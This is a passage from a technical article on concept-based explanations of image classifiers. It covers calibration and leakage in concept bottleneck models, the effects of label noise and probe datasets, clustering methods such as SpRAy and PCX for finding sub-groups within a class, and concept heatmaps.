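| Energy-based CBM (predicts concepts and class jointly) | 3.12 | 10.88 | 12.09 |
| Stochastic CBM (models correlations between concepts) | 1.79 | 2.35 | 1.67 |
| Park's latent-class CBM | 1.09 | 0.97 | 1.47 |

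Park's own latent-class model is the best calibrated. It treats each image as a mixture of typical combinations of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body". Adding the same structure to the concept embedding model reduced its calibration error on the birds from 3.13 to 0.77. Hard models, which pass zeros and ones to the head, are calibrated about as well as soft ones. The training objective does affect calibration. When Park gave the concept labels a tenth of the usual weight on CIFAR-10, the latent-class model's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.0%, but its calibration error rose from 0.97 to 1.73.

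Calibration was much worse on artificial data that were hard to predict. The soft CBM got 62% of the concepts right, with a calibration error of 22 points. Its mean squared error was 0.284, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. Its probabilities were too extreme, and averaging them would not necessarily have removed the error.

The small errors in the table don't rule out a large error for a single class. Each bird species supplies about 0.5% of the test photographs, so if a concept's average for one species were wrong by 100 points, the overall error would rise by at most half a point. The errors also depend on the labels. CLIP labelled the concepts for both CIFAR datasets, and the bird labels come from a majority vote within each species. A model that matches these labels perfectly is calibrated to CLIP's output or to the typical bird of a species, and not necessarily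 to what is in the photograph.

### Averaging inside an image

Some class averages are calculated from scores that are already averages over the parts of each image. A transformer, the type of network used in most current language and vision models, splits its input into tokens, which are small patches of an image or pieces of words. Researchers can score every token in an image for a concept and average those scores.

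In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of tokens that show a concept with those of tokens from inputs without it. The two sets overlap heavily. Even in the best layers, an average of only about 40% of the tokens with the concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens without it. For example, in a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog's patches scored fairly high for "person". Only the very highest-scoring tokens with the concept, which the paper calls SuperActivators, score clearly above the tokens without it.

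Suppose snow fills ten of an image's 100 patches, and those patches score 0.9 for snow while all the others score 0.1. The image averages 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an image without snow, so a and b differ by only 0.08. If we use the highest patch score instead of the average, they differ by 0.8. The average also depends on how much of the image the snow fills.

Goldberg and colleagues detected concepts better with the highest-scoring token than with the average on all six of their main datasets. The F1 score rose from 0.67 to 0.83 on everyday photographs and from 0.28 to 0.45 on texts labelled for emotions. For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold let through only the top 5–10% of tokens that show the concept. They trace this to attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. They prove that an attention head that attends to a concept and writes it back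 widens the gaps between tokens, and that it can widen them most where the scores are already high. For concepts from sparse autoencoders, however, the choice of threshold made little difference.

These experiments measured how well a concept is detected, not how common it is. Counting the images whose highest token passes a threshold still gives b + (a − b) · share, where b is the false-alarm rate at that threshold. A longer text also has more tokens that might pass the threshold by chance, so b can differ between classes whose texts differ in length.

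### When the concept labels are wrong

A detector can learn its bias from the labels. Suppose that someone flips each concept label with probability q. The share of images labelled as having the concept becomes

q + (1 − 2q) · true share

With q = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6 · share, the same formula as for the snow detector. A model that reproduced the labels' frequencies perfectly would therefore give the red foxes an average of 0.23 and would pass a calibration test against similarly flipped labels.

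Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped labels in this way and trained CBMs on the resulting data. They called a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. The table gives the results for birds.

| Labels flipped | Species correct | All concepts correct | Susceptible concepts correct | Other concepts correct |
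|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 96.5% | – | – |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 66.5% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 39.6% | 98.6% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the model still gets 85% of concepts right, but its errors are concentrated in a minority of susceptible concepts, where it does worse than a coin toss. These concepts also matter most for a class profile. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible. The flips also made rare and frequent concepts look more alike, as the formula predicts. At this flip rate, a concept present in 5% of images is labeled as present in 41%, and one present in 95% is labeled as present in 59%.

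The damage from wrong labels depends on the dataset. On a set of animal photographs, flipping 20% of the labels lowered class accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%. With 20% of labels flipped, a different training method raised accuracy on the susceptible bird concepts from 66.5% to 70.3%. This method favours solutions where small changes to the network hardly affect the loss. *Preference Optimization for Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that wrong concept labels reduce performance by 25% in some cases, and proposes a different loss function to limit the harm.

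The correction is easiest for random flips, because they affect every class equally. People's mistakes are spread less evenly across classes. For example, someone labelling birds will miss leg colour more often in a species that usually sits on water, so no single pair of a and b fits all the species.

### When the images change

To explain a network without a concept layer, researchers need a probe dataset, a set of images with concept labels. The probe dataset is often not the data the network was trained on. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal.

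One method predicts the network's output for a scene from the concept labels, using as few concepts as possible. For an ice-hockey arena, the top concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a corn field, the top concepts with Pascal included "dog". A second method names individual units of the network after the concept that activates them most, and 60 of 123 units got very different names with the two datasets. The concept directions that TCAV uses also differed. Directions for the same concept were nearly unrelated in the two datasets, with an average similarity below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical, although each direction detected its concept well in its own dataset.

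Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' contents are the cause. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Better detectors wouldn't solve this, because the hockey and corn-field explanations already used human labels. An average over "corn fields" always depends on which collection of corn fields was used, so anyone reporting the average should name the collection.

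Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, tried to make explanations less sensitive to this choice. They point out that a method can't reliably estimate a concept's importance if the concept is missing from the probe dataset, hard to recognise, or absent from the network's internal activity. Their method, U-ACE, therefore gives each concept value an error range:

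concept value = cos θ · cos α ± sin θ · sin α

Here θ is the angle between CLIP's representations of the image and of the concept's name, and α measures how poorly the concept can be read from the network. If the network encodes the concept well, α is near zero and the range is narrow. U-ACE then fits a linear model from concepts to class scores, shrinks each weight towards zero in proportion to the concept's uncertainty, and gives each concept an importance with an error bar.

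Piratla and colleagues compared methods by converting importances to ranks between 0 and 1 and measuring how far the ranks moved between ADE20k and Pascal. The average shift was 0.19 for U-ACE and 0.32 to 0.41 for the other methods. Ranks based on human concept labels shifted by 0.41, which again suggests that detection errors are not the main cause. Stability alone is weak evidence, since a method that set every importance to zero would be perfectly stable. But U-ACE's explanations were also the closest to those from human labels on both datasets. In a separate test with 2,020 candidate concepts, U-ACE ranked a known misleading feature, such as a door for the class "doormat", among the top ten for 25 of 40 classes. Two other methods did so for 14 and 22 classes.

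### Leakage

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. The median score on a measure of detection quality that adjusts for rarity was 2.3% for bird concepts and 65.9% for bird species. The comparison favours the species, because the concept detectors were simple linear models on top of a network trained for another purpose. Still, if a network can recognise a crow more easily than a black wing, it may learn to recognise the crow and derive the wing value from that. The concept value then contains information about the class beyond whether the concept is present, which is called leakage.

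The decimals of a soft value are enough to separate two classes that share a concept. Suppose all crows and ravens have black wings, and the detector gives crows 0.97 and ravens 0.91. Both values correctly indicate black wings. But if the head's weight for black wings is 50 points higher for "crow" than for "raven", the gap of 0.06 becomes a difference of 3 points, which is enough to separate the species. Joint training encourages such gaps because they reduce the class error a lot and raise the concept error only slightly. Rounding both values to 1 removes the gap.

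An average of leaky values depends on the class itself as well as on how common the concept is. Every bird of both species has black wings, yet the averages of 0.97 and 0.91 make black wings look more common among crows. With a few hundred photographs per species, the gap would be statistically significant, and it would recur in new photographs. The averages correctly describe the head's input, but "black wings" is the wrong label for what distinguishes the two species.

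The averages can also be correct despite leakage. The toy model gives every husky a 0.5 for blue eyes and every wolf a 0.1. If half of the huskies and a tenth of the wolves have blue eyes, both averages are right. But an animal's value identifies its species without showing whether that particular animal has blue eyes.

Alshami and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted value and the true concept each reveal about the class:

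leakage = (information in the predicted value − information in the true concept) / uncertainty about the class

Negative results count as zero. For blue eyes, the predicted value provides 1 bit of information because it identifies which of two equally common species the animal belongs to. The true eye colour would provide only 0.15 bits. The uncertainty about the class is 1 bit, so the leakage score is (1 − 0.15) / 1 = 0.85.

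In CBM-Bench, hard models had leakage scores of almost zero on all three datasets. Soft models scored higher, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, whose concepts are parts of objects, such as "car body" or "bird wing". Many classes there share the same parts, so the true concepts leave the class uncertain and the model gains more from leaking. On PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, a classifier that received the true concepts got about 12% of images right. Hard CBMs reached 9–10%, but soft ones reached 71–75%, so most of the soft models' success must come from information that the concept labels don't contain. Their concept accuracy was still 98–99%, which shows that high concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference on the bird dataset.

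Park tested models by retraining them after shuffling the concept labels among the images, which made the concept names meaningless. On CIFAR-100, the hard and latent-class models fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance level. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues still classified 65.3% of images correctly, about as many as with the proper labels. Its average concept values would still differ between classes and could look convincing in a table, even though the concept names were assigned at random.

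A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model responds to the concept in the picture. Alshami and colleagues also tested the bird models on synthetic images in which one attribute replaces another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases and correctly marked the old one as absent in 50–61%. These results are consistent with the models memorising a list of concepts for each species. A model that did this would have nearly perfect class averages and little leakage on the voted bird labels, because those labels are the same for every bird of a species.

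### Retraining, and the interval to report

A class average also depends on the training run. Two runs on the same data give different models because networks start from random weights and process the data in random order. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) studied how this variation affects concept explanations of a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second segments of heart recordings. They used TCAV at three depths of the network to test three concepts: irregular spacing of beats, abnormal beats, and closeness to a change of rhythm. They built the concept directions from recordings without fibrillation so that the directions wouldn't simply reproduce the diagnosis.

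In the original model, eight of the nine associations were highly significant over 200 random resamplings. The researchers then retrained the network four times with new random seeds. Four of the eight associations were significant in the opposite direction in at least one retrained model. In the middle layer, for instance, irregular spacing counted significantly against fibrillation in two of the five models and in favour of it in two others. The paper classes three of the nine associations as replicated and two as inconclusive. One of those three was not significant in the original model, so by the paper's own rule only two replicated, both in the early layer.

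We can't tell from five models of one design how common such reversals are, but their differences show that resampling within a single model, however often, doesn't measure the variation between models. Average presence in a CBM should be steadier than these associations, because the labels give each concept value the same target in every run. In Park's ten runs on the birds, the soft CBM's concept accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points. But that figure covers all species and concepts together, and the average for one concept in one species could vary much more.

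Anyone who publishes a class average should therefore give an interval that covers both sources of variation. Let s be the standard deviation of the concept value over the n images of the class, and d the standard deviation of the class average over R retrained models. If all the models use the same images, then approximately

standard error = √(s²/n + d²/R)

If the harness values of 100 huskies have s = 0.4, and five training runs give class averages of 0.42, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.58, the mean is 0.50 and d is 0.06. The sampling error over huskies alone is 0.04, and adding the variation between models raises the standard error to 0.048. An interval of two standard errors on either side of the mean runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, but it should be somewhat wider because five runs give only a rough estimate of d. Even with a million photographs, the standard error would be 0.027, and only training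 more models would reduce it. For a statement about one finished model rather than the training method, the sampling error of 0.04 is enough.

Neither term covers bias. With 1,000 red foxes, the interval for snow would run from 0.21 to 0.25, far from the true 5%, and retraining on the same labels might reproduce the error every time. An interval for how common a concept is should therefore be built around the corrected share and include the uncertainty in a and b, or come from a hand-labelled sample of the class. An interval for an average contribution should be reported with the number of retrained models that agree on the sign, because +0.7 in one model and −0.7 in another average to zero.

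## How can the sub-groups inside a class be found and shown?

The simplest way to find sub-groups is to plot every example instead of the average. For the toy huskies, snow and blue eyes have the same class average, but the histogram of snow probabilities has two equally tall bars, at 0.1 and 0.9, while the histogram for blue eyes has a single bar at 0.5.

To compare many concepts at once, we can draw a row for each concept and place a dot for each example at the concept's contribution. With a linear head, each row is the histogram of the concept's probabilities scaled by its weight, so a concept that varies a lot but has a tiny weight appears as a narrow band. If we sort the rows by standard deviation, snow and harness come first, with 1.2 each, and blue eyes and fur have 0.

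Such rows don't show which concepts occur together, so the huskies look the same as a breed that has both snow and harness or neither. A scatter plot of snow against harness separates the two breeds, because the huskies lie in two opposite corners and the other breed lies in the remaining two.

A bird model has 6,216 pairs of concepts, too many to look at. Plotting only the most strongly correlated pairs can mislead. With only about 30 training photographs per species, strong correlations can arise by chance. Even if no two concepts were related, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 310 pairs. Pair plots can also miss patterns among three concepts. Suppose every photograph shows either none or exactly two of three concepts, and the four possibilities are equally common. Every pair then looks unrelated, although no photograph shows just one of the concepts or all three.

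A map can combine all the concepts by placing examples with similar explanations close together. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) draws such maps from the importance of each concept in each image, so neighbouring images are those the model classified in a similar way, whether or not its internal activity was similar. However, the algorithms that draw these maps, such as t-SNE and UMAP, preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, and they can show clumps in data that have no groups. The paper also counts how often each concept is the most important one, which would be snow for half of the huskies and harness for the other half.

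### Clustering heatmaps

Researchers looked for sub-groups in explanations before they had concepts to work with. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) clustered heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a class score. They computed the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed to the next layer.

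Their method, SpRAy, compares the heatmaps of all images in a class. In one common version, the similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

similarity = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarities form a network of images, and SpRAy looks for parts of it with few links between them. It does this by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the similarities. Each completely separate part produces one eigenvalue of zero, so a few values near zero followed by a large gap suggest distinct clusters.

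Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier and found four clusters among pictures of horses. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The tag forms two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, presumably because a heatmap records only where the evidence is.

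SpRAy also revealed that a neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make their pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Averaging the heatmaps would not have helped. The average for ships, for example, highlights only the centre of the picture, although the network relies on the sails of some ships and the bow or wheelhouse of others.

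Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show that SpRAy works on a simple case in which half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clear clusters, one for recognition by colour and one for recognition by shape. On harder data, SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or one group was very small. Because two concepts, such as colour and texture, can occupy the same pixels, Delzer and Bender recommend clustering the relevances of a deeper layer, where the network represents concepts more separately.

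### Prototypes of a class

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) clusters concepts instead of pixels. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues developed it for ordinary image networks in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023). PCX treats each unit in a chosen layer as a concept, and people infer its meaning from the image patches for which the unit matters most.

PCX first uses LRP to compute the relevance of every concept for every training image of a class, which gives each image a list of numbers like the contributions in a CBM. It then describes the lists for the class with a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell curves in many dimensions:

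density = λ₁·N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂·N(μ₂, Σ₂) + … + λₘ·N(μₘ, Σₘ)

Each Gaussian stands for one typical way the classifier recognises the class. Its share of the class is λ, its centre μ is the prototype, and its covariance Σ describes how the concepts vary around the centre. Since no image lies exactly at the centre, PCX illustrates each prototype with the training images closest to it.

For a new image with relevances ν, PCX finds the Gaussian under which ν is most likely and subtracts its mean μ from ν. Positive entries in the result mark concepts that the model used more than usual, and negative entries mark those it used less. In one photograph of a flamingo, the model relied on water more than usual and on the colour red less. The likelihood also shows how unusual the image is overall. It accounts for covariance, so an odd combination of concepts can make an image unusual even if each value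 is normal.

With two Gaussians, the contributions of the toy huskies would give these prototypes:

| | Share | Snow | Harness | Blue eyes | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 50% | +1.2 | −0.45 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Prototype 2 | 50% | −1.2 | +1.95 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Class profile | 100% | 0 | +0.75 | +0.2 | 0 |

A wolf in snow, which the model misclassifies as a husky, has concept contributions of +1.2, −0.75, −0.2 and 0. The model's reliance on snow looks unusual compared with the class profile, but normal for a husky compared with prototype 1. The wolf's contributions differ from that prototype's for harness (−0.3) and blue eyes (−0.4).

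Dreyer and colleagues found several surprising groups in ImageNet. For the class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers many of the pictures. A cluster of unusual images showed cats sitting in boxes, and the model used the cats as evidence for "carton". When the researchers allowed more prototypes, these pictures had their own prototype. Other prototypes showed white wolves behind fences, tennis balls with dogs, and tigers mislabelled as "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat.

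PCX can find both common and rare model behaviors, but it doesn't flag the common ones as unusual. In one test, the model classified a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset as a "Windsor tie", and PCX failed to flag it. Many training pictures of ties were blurry, so blur was part of a prototype. Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes before using them to judge new images.

### Relevances, activations and the number of prototypes

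Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on groups with known members, using eight animal classes from one family, such as eight breeds of terrier. They computed prototypes from half of the images and assigned the other half to those prototypes. Random guessing would get 12.5% right. The table gives the percentage of correct assignments for three networks, averaged over their layers.

| Values used for each concept | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
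|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (LRP) | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| Gradient times input | 56.2 | 66.3 | 50.8 |
| Highest activation | 27.5 | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| Mean activation | 24.8 | 41.6 | 36.1 |

Relevances separate the groups much better than activations, which only show which concepts are present. But these groups are whole classes that the network was trained to distinguish. Sub-groups within a class may be harder to separate because the network was not trained to distinguish them.

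In a CBM with a linear head, the choice between probabilities and contributions should matter less. Because the weights are fixed, switching between them only stretches and shifts the axes. A mixture of Gaussians with unrestricted covariances finds the same groups either way, as long as no weight is zero. Simpler methods such as k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest centre, depend on the scale. For these methods, contributions are the better choice because they keep a concept that varies a lot but matters little to the prediction from determining the groups.

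More prototypes describe a class in finer detail. With one prototype, the class "fireboat" appears as a boat spraying water, while four prototypes also show boats that aren't spraying. Assignments to known groups also improve, but the prototypes become less stable. Dreyer and colleagues measured stability by computing prototypes on different subsets of the data and comparing each with its closest counterpart. PCX has no automatic rule for choosing the number of prototypes.

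Estimating the covariances also takes a lot of data. With 112 concepts, each Gaussian has 6,328 variances and covariances, which are impossible to estimate from 30 photographs of a bird species. One would have to ignore the correlations, use fewer concepts or switch to k-means. In the tests with animal classes, k-means got 55.7%, 62.8% and 66.9% correct, only slightly worse than the full mixture.

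### Later clustering methods

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extended PCX to networks that find cars and flood water in drone photographs. The four prototypes for cars were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11% of the training examples. A new detection assigned to this group deserves less trust. In one photograph, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX flagged the detection because the concept "white vehicle side windows" was much more relevant than in the nearest prototype.

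Heydari and colleagues conclude that the network "has developed 4 different strategies" for detecting cars, but they had set the number of clusters to four. With another setting, they might also have found white vans or half-hidden cars.

*Cluster Paths* (2025) clusters a network's activity separately at several layers and describes each image by the sequence of clusters it falls into. Among the celebrity photos that one network classified as blond, two sequences differed only at the earliest of these layers, where one cluster contained warm-coloured scenes and the other contained platinum hair and strong contrasts. A division in an early layer may therefore have no effect on the decision.

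*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) divides concepts, instead of classes, into sub-concepts. One version clusters the examples that have a concept separately from those that lack it, and assigns each example to exactly one cluster. The paper's main method uses a sparse autoencoder, which allows an example to have several sub-concepts at once.

### Latent classes shared between species

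The latent-class CBM developed by Park also contains a mixture, but its groups are not sub-groups of a class. It assumes that each image belongs to one of K latent classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts. The probability of a whole list of concept values c for an image x is

P(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · Πⱼ P(cⱼ | latent class k, x)

Here πₖ(x) is the probability that the image belongs to latent class k. The product means that concepts are independent within a latent class, but they can still be related across the whole dataset. In Park's example, three in four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one in four of those without. Among people who are dressed up, those with and without earrings are equally likely to wear a necklace. Earrings make a necklace more likely only because they suggest that someone is dressed up.

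Training doesn't tie the latent classes to species, and many latent classes contain several species. Latent class 196 includes blackbirds, a grackle, a cowbird, a crow and an ani, which belong to three families but are all uniformly black. Another is made up of several gulls and the Laysan albatross, which all have a white body and a dark back. In the toy data, the snowy huskies and the snowy wolves would probably share a latent class, because both have snow and rarely have a harness.

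One could still look for sub-groups by checking whether the images of one class fall into several latent classes. This is unlikely to work for the birds, because Park uses the voted labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. Before training, an algorithm sorts the images into latent classes by these labels alone, so all photographs of a species start in the same latent class. Labels made separately for each photograph would be more suitable.

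### Splitting the data until the effects agree

Clustering groups examples but doesn't give a rule for which examples belong in each group. Regional explanations can provide such a rule by splitting the data on conditions such as "working day" or "snow above 0.5" until the model behaves similarly within each part.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the time and the weather. To see the effect of the hour in one case, one can vary it from 0 to 23, keep everything else fixed and plot the predictions. Repeating this for many cases gives a curve for each. The curves for working days peak in the rush hours and those for other days peak in the afternoon, so the average curve fits neither kind of day.

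GRANITE measures how much the individual curves differ from the average curve, ignoring differences in overall height, and sums this disagreement over all features. It tries up to 40 cut points per feature and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It then repeats the search within each part and undoes splits that barely reduce the disagreement. It split the rental data by working day and then by hour.

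Herbinger and colleagues learned the splits on training data and measured the disagreement on test data. The table shows the percentage of disagreement that remained.

| Levels of splitting | Largest number of parts | Boosted trees | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. A gradual change needs many parts, which makes the explanation harder to read.

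*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) clusters examples by the importance of their features. Its method, R-LOCO, trains one model with all the features and, for each feature, another model without it. A feature's importance for an example is how much worse the prediction gets without that feature. R-LOCO gives every example in a cluster the cluster's average importances as its explanation.

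R-LOCO was tested on formulas whose important features are known. One formula equals X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is negative or zero, and X₃ + X₄ when X₆ is positive. An explanation should therefore rank X₁ and X₂ highest for examples in the first case, and X₃ and X₄ highest for those in the second. The table gives the percentage of important features that each method ranked at the top, excluding features such as X₆ that only determine which sum applies.

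| Method | Sums | Sums with curved terms | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Clusters based on the inputs | 89 | 74 | 65 |
| One average for all examples | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Local Shapley values | 41 | 30 | 44 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted around each example) | 53 | 43 | 44 |

R-LOCO is nearly perfect when given the true groups, so most of its errors come from the clustering. The comparison puts Shapley values at a disadvantage because they measure an example against the whole dataset, and so give some credit to features that matter only in the other group. On real diabetes data, masking the features that R-LOCO ranked highest damaged the predictions more than masking those chosen by any other method. On Californian housing data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but another regional method did slightly better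 after that.

### From input features to concepts

GRANITE and R-LOCO were built for tables of input features, such as temperature or hour. Herbinger and colleagues mention concepts for vision models as a possible extension. For a CBM, one could treat the concept probabilities as the input features and the head as the model.

With a linear head, though, the version of GRANITE used for the bicycles would find no sub-groups. Raising the snow probability by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the husky score in every photograph, so all the curves are parallel. The two halves of the class contain different concepts, but each concept has the same effect on the score in both. If the head had a term such as 4·snow·harness, the effect of snow would depend on the harness, and GRANITE could split the data by harness.

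Another version of GRANITE looks for features that depend on each other, so it would work even with the linear head. It compares the average score for huskies with a snow probability of 0.9, which is 1.595, with the average when snow stays at 0.9 but the other concepts are taken from all huskies. The second average is 2.795, because half of these combinations have both snow and a harness. After a split at a snow probability of 0.5, both averages are 1.595 in each half. The method would thus find the two halves and describe them with a simple rule, provided that the snow value really measures snow.

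R-LOCO would need one extra head trained for each concept, or 112 for the bird model. This takes little compute, because the concept values don't have to be recomputed. But the importances would measure how much a concept adds to the newly trained heads rather than how much it contributes in the original one. When two concepts carry the same information, such as "multi-coloured breast" and "solid breast", leaving out either would make little difference, so both might look unimportant.

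R-LOCO's importances can also lose the sign of an effect. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a formula that equals X₂ when X₁ is positive or zero and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. With squared errors, each feature has the same importance in both cases, so clustering can't separate the cases without a signed measure. The same problem occurs with the toy wolves. The absolute contributions of snow, harness and blue eyes are 1.2, 0.75 and 0.2 for every wolf, although the model misclassifies only the wolves in snow. Clustering the signed contributions separates those wolves from the others.

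### Are the groups real?

Most clustering algorithms divide any data into as many groups as the user requests, so the groups may be artefacts. One way to test this is to fit mixture models with one, two and three groups to part of the class, then compute the likelihood of the remaining examples under each model. If two groups fit those examples no better than one, the data provide no evidence for dividing the class.

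Park made this kind of comparison for whole datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average negative log-likelihood of the test images' concept labels (lower is better) was 44.0 with one latent class, 36.3 with ten, 34.3 with 50 and 33.2 with 200. Using more than one group clearly helps, but no particular number stands out. Park chose among 10, 50 and 200 for the final models by classification accuracy on validation data, so the chosen number is useful for prediction but may not match the number of natural groups.

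If two Gaussians fit a class's concept probabilities better than one, that doesn't prove the class has separate sub-groups. Two Gaussians also fit a single lopsided hump better, and concept probabilities are often lopsided because they pile up near 0 or 1. Amoukou and Brunel suggest checking how much importances vary within each cluster, but this variation falls even when a uniform cloud of points is split. Splitting a single bell curve at its mean lowers the variance within the parts by 64%. A real division should lower the variance by clearly more than the same algorithm does on artificial data without groups.

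The same caution applies to regional splits. If a model multiplies two evenly spread features centred on zero, splitting one of them at zero reduces the squared disagreement to 25% of its original value, even though nothing changes abruptly there. GRANITE's drop to about 30% after one split therefore does not by itself show that there are two kinds of day. The curves are better evidence, because their shapes differ between working days and other days.

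Another check is whether the groups reappear in different samples of the class. If they don't, they are suspect. Stable groups can still be meaningless, because an algorithm may split a single elongated cloud of points in the same place every time. In the PCX experiments, prototypes based on mean activations were more stable than those based on relevances in two of the three networks, with scores of about 99 compared with 91 or 92, but they were much worse at recognising known groups. Retraining the classifier is also useful, because a group may exist in only one version of it.

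Small sub-groups are hard to confirm in any of these ways. If 5% of the birds of a species have unusual plumage, a sample of 30 photographs contains 1.5 of them on average and has a 21% chance of containing none. Finding no sub-group in such a sample therefore does not show that the species is uniform.

The exact number of groups matters less if the aim is to explain individual predictions. On the formula with two sums, R-LOCO with k-means found 98% of the important features with two clusters, 97% with four, 96% with eight and 97% with 20. Splitting a real group further did little harm in this test, but merging two real groups brings back the problems of the class average. Someone describing the class has to read every group, however, so it helps to merge similar groups again.

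Finally, someone should look at a random sample of each group's members and some cases near the boundary. The images closest to the centre make a group look more uniform than it is. One can also train a small decision tree to predict the groups from the inputs. For the formula with two sums, the tree split first on the sign of X₆, which is the true rule. When the clusters were based on the inputs instead, the tree split first on irrelevant features.

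Even a real group doesn't prove that the model uses the feature its members share. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by changing the pictures. Cutting the source tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's predictions but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

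## Do concept heatmaps show where the evidence is?

The heatmaps that Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered trace a class score back to the pixels. They can show that a classifier relied on the corner of a horse picture, but a person has to work out that the classifier was responding to the source tag. A concept heatmap traces one concept's value instead, so the highlighted area is already labeled. The heatmap for "harness" should be bright where the model detected the harness.

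### Tracing one concept back to the picture

Many concept heatmaps use Grad-CAM, a method originally designed for class scores. The late layers of an image network produce a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly one feature responds at each position. Grad-CAM adds up the grids, weighting each by its effect on the output. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, adapt it by replacing the class score with a concept's score:

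heat at position p = β₁·A₁(p) + β₂·A₂(p) + …, with negative totals set to 0

Here Aₖ(p) is the value of grid k at position p, and βₖ is the gradient of the concept's score with respect to that grid, averaged over all positions. The result is then enlarged to the size of the photograph.

Earlier methods produced concept heatmaps for networks without a concept layer. Concept relevance propagation extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by following only the relevance that flows through the units for one concept, but a person still has to guess what those units stand for.

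*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) also discovers the concepts automatically. It cuts the images of a class into crops, splits the network's activity on the crops into a few recurring patterns, and describes each image by the amount of each pattern in it. Finding these amounts requires solving an optimisation problem, so CRAFT calculates how the solution changes with the pixels. In the paper's example, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon a "shovel". The two most influential patterns appeared to be dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and the ski trousers people wear to clear snow.

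### Detecting a concept and supporting a class

A concept heatmap shows where the model detected the concept, which may not be where the evidence for the class lies. In a CBM with a linear head, the two are related. Before negative totals are set to 0,

class heat at p = w(y,1)·(heat of concept 1 at p) + … + w(y,k)·(heat of concept k at p)

For a toy husky in the snow, the fur heatmap would cover the dog and the snow heatmap the ground. Software often scales each heatmap to its own maximum, so both could look equally bright, even though snow has a weight of 3 and fur a weight of 0.1. The class heatmap would mostly highlight the ground. Readers therefore need to see each concept's contribution beside its heatmap. Kuroki and Yamasaki measure the contribution separately, by masking the features that matter most for the concept and recording how far the class probability falls.

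A heatmap can't locate evidence that comes from a concept's absence. The missing harness contributes −0.45 to the snowy husky's score, but no place in the photograph shows a missing harness. After scaling, the harness heatmap might still have a bright spot, perhaps on a dark strip of fur.

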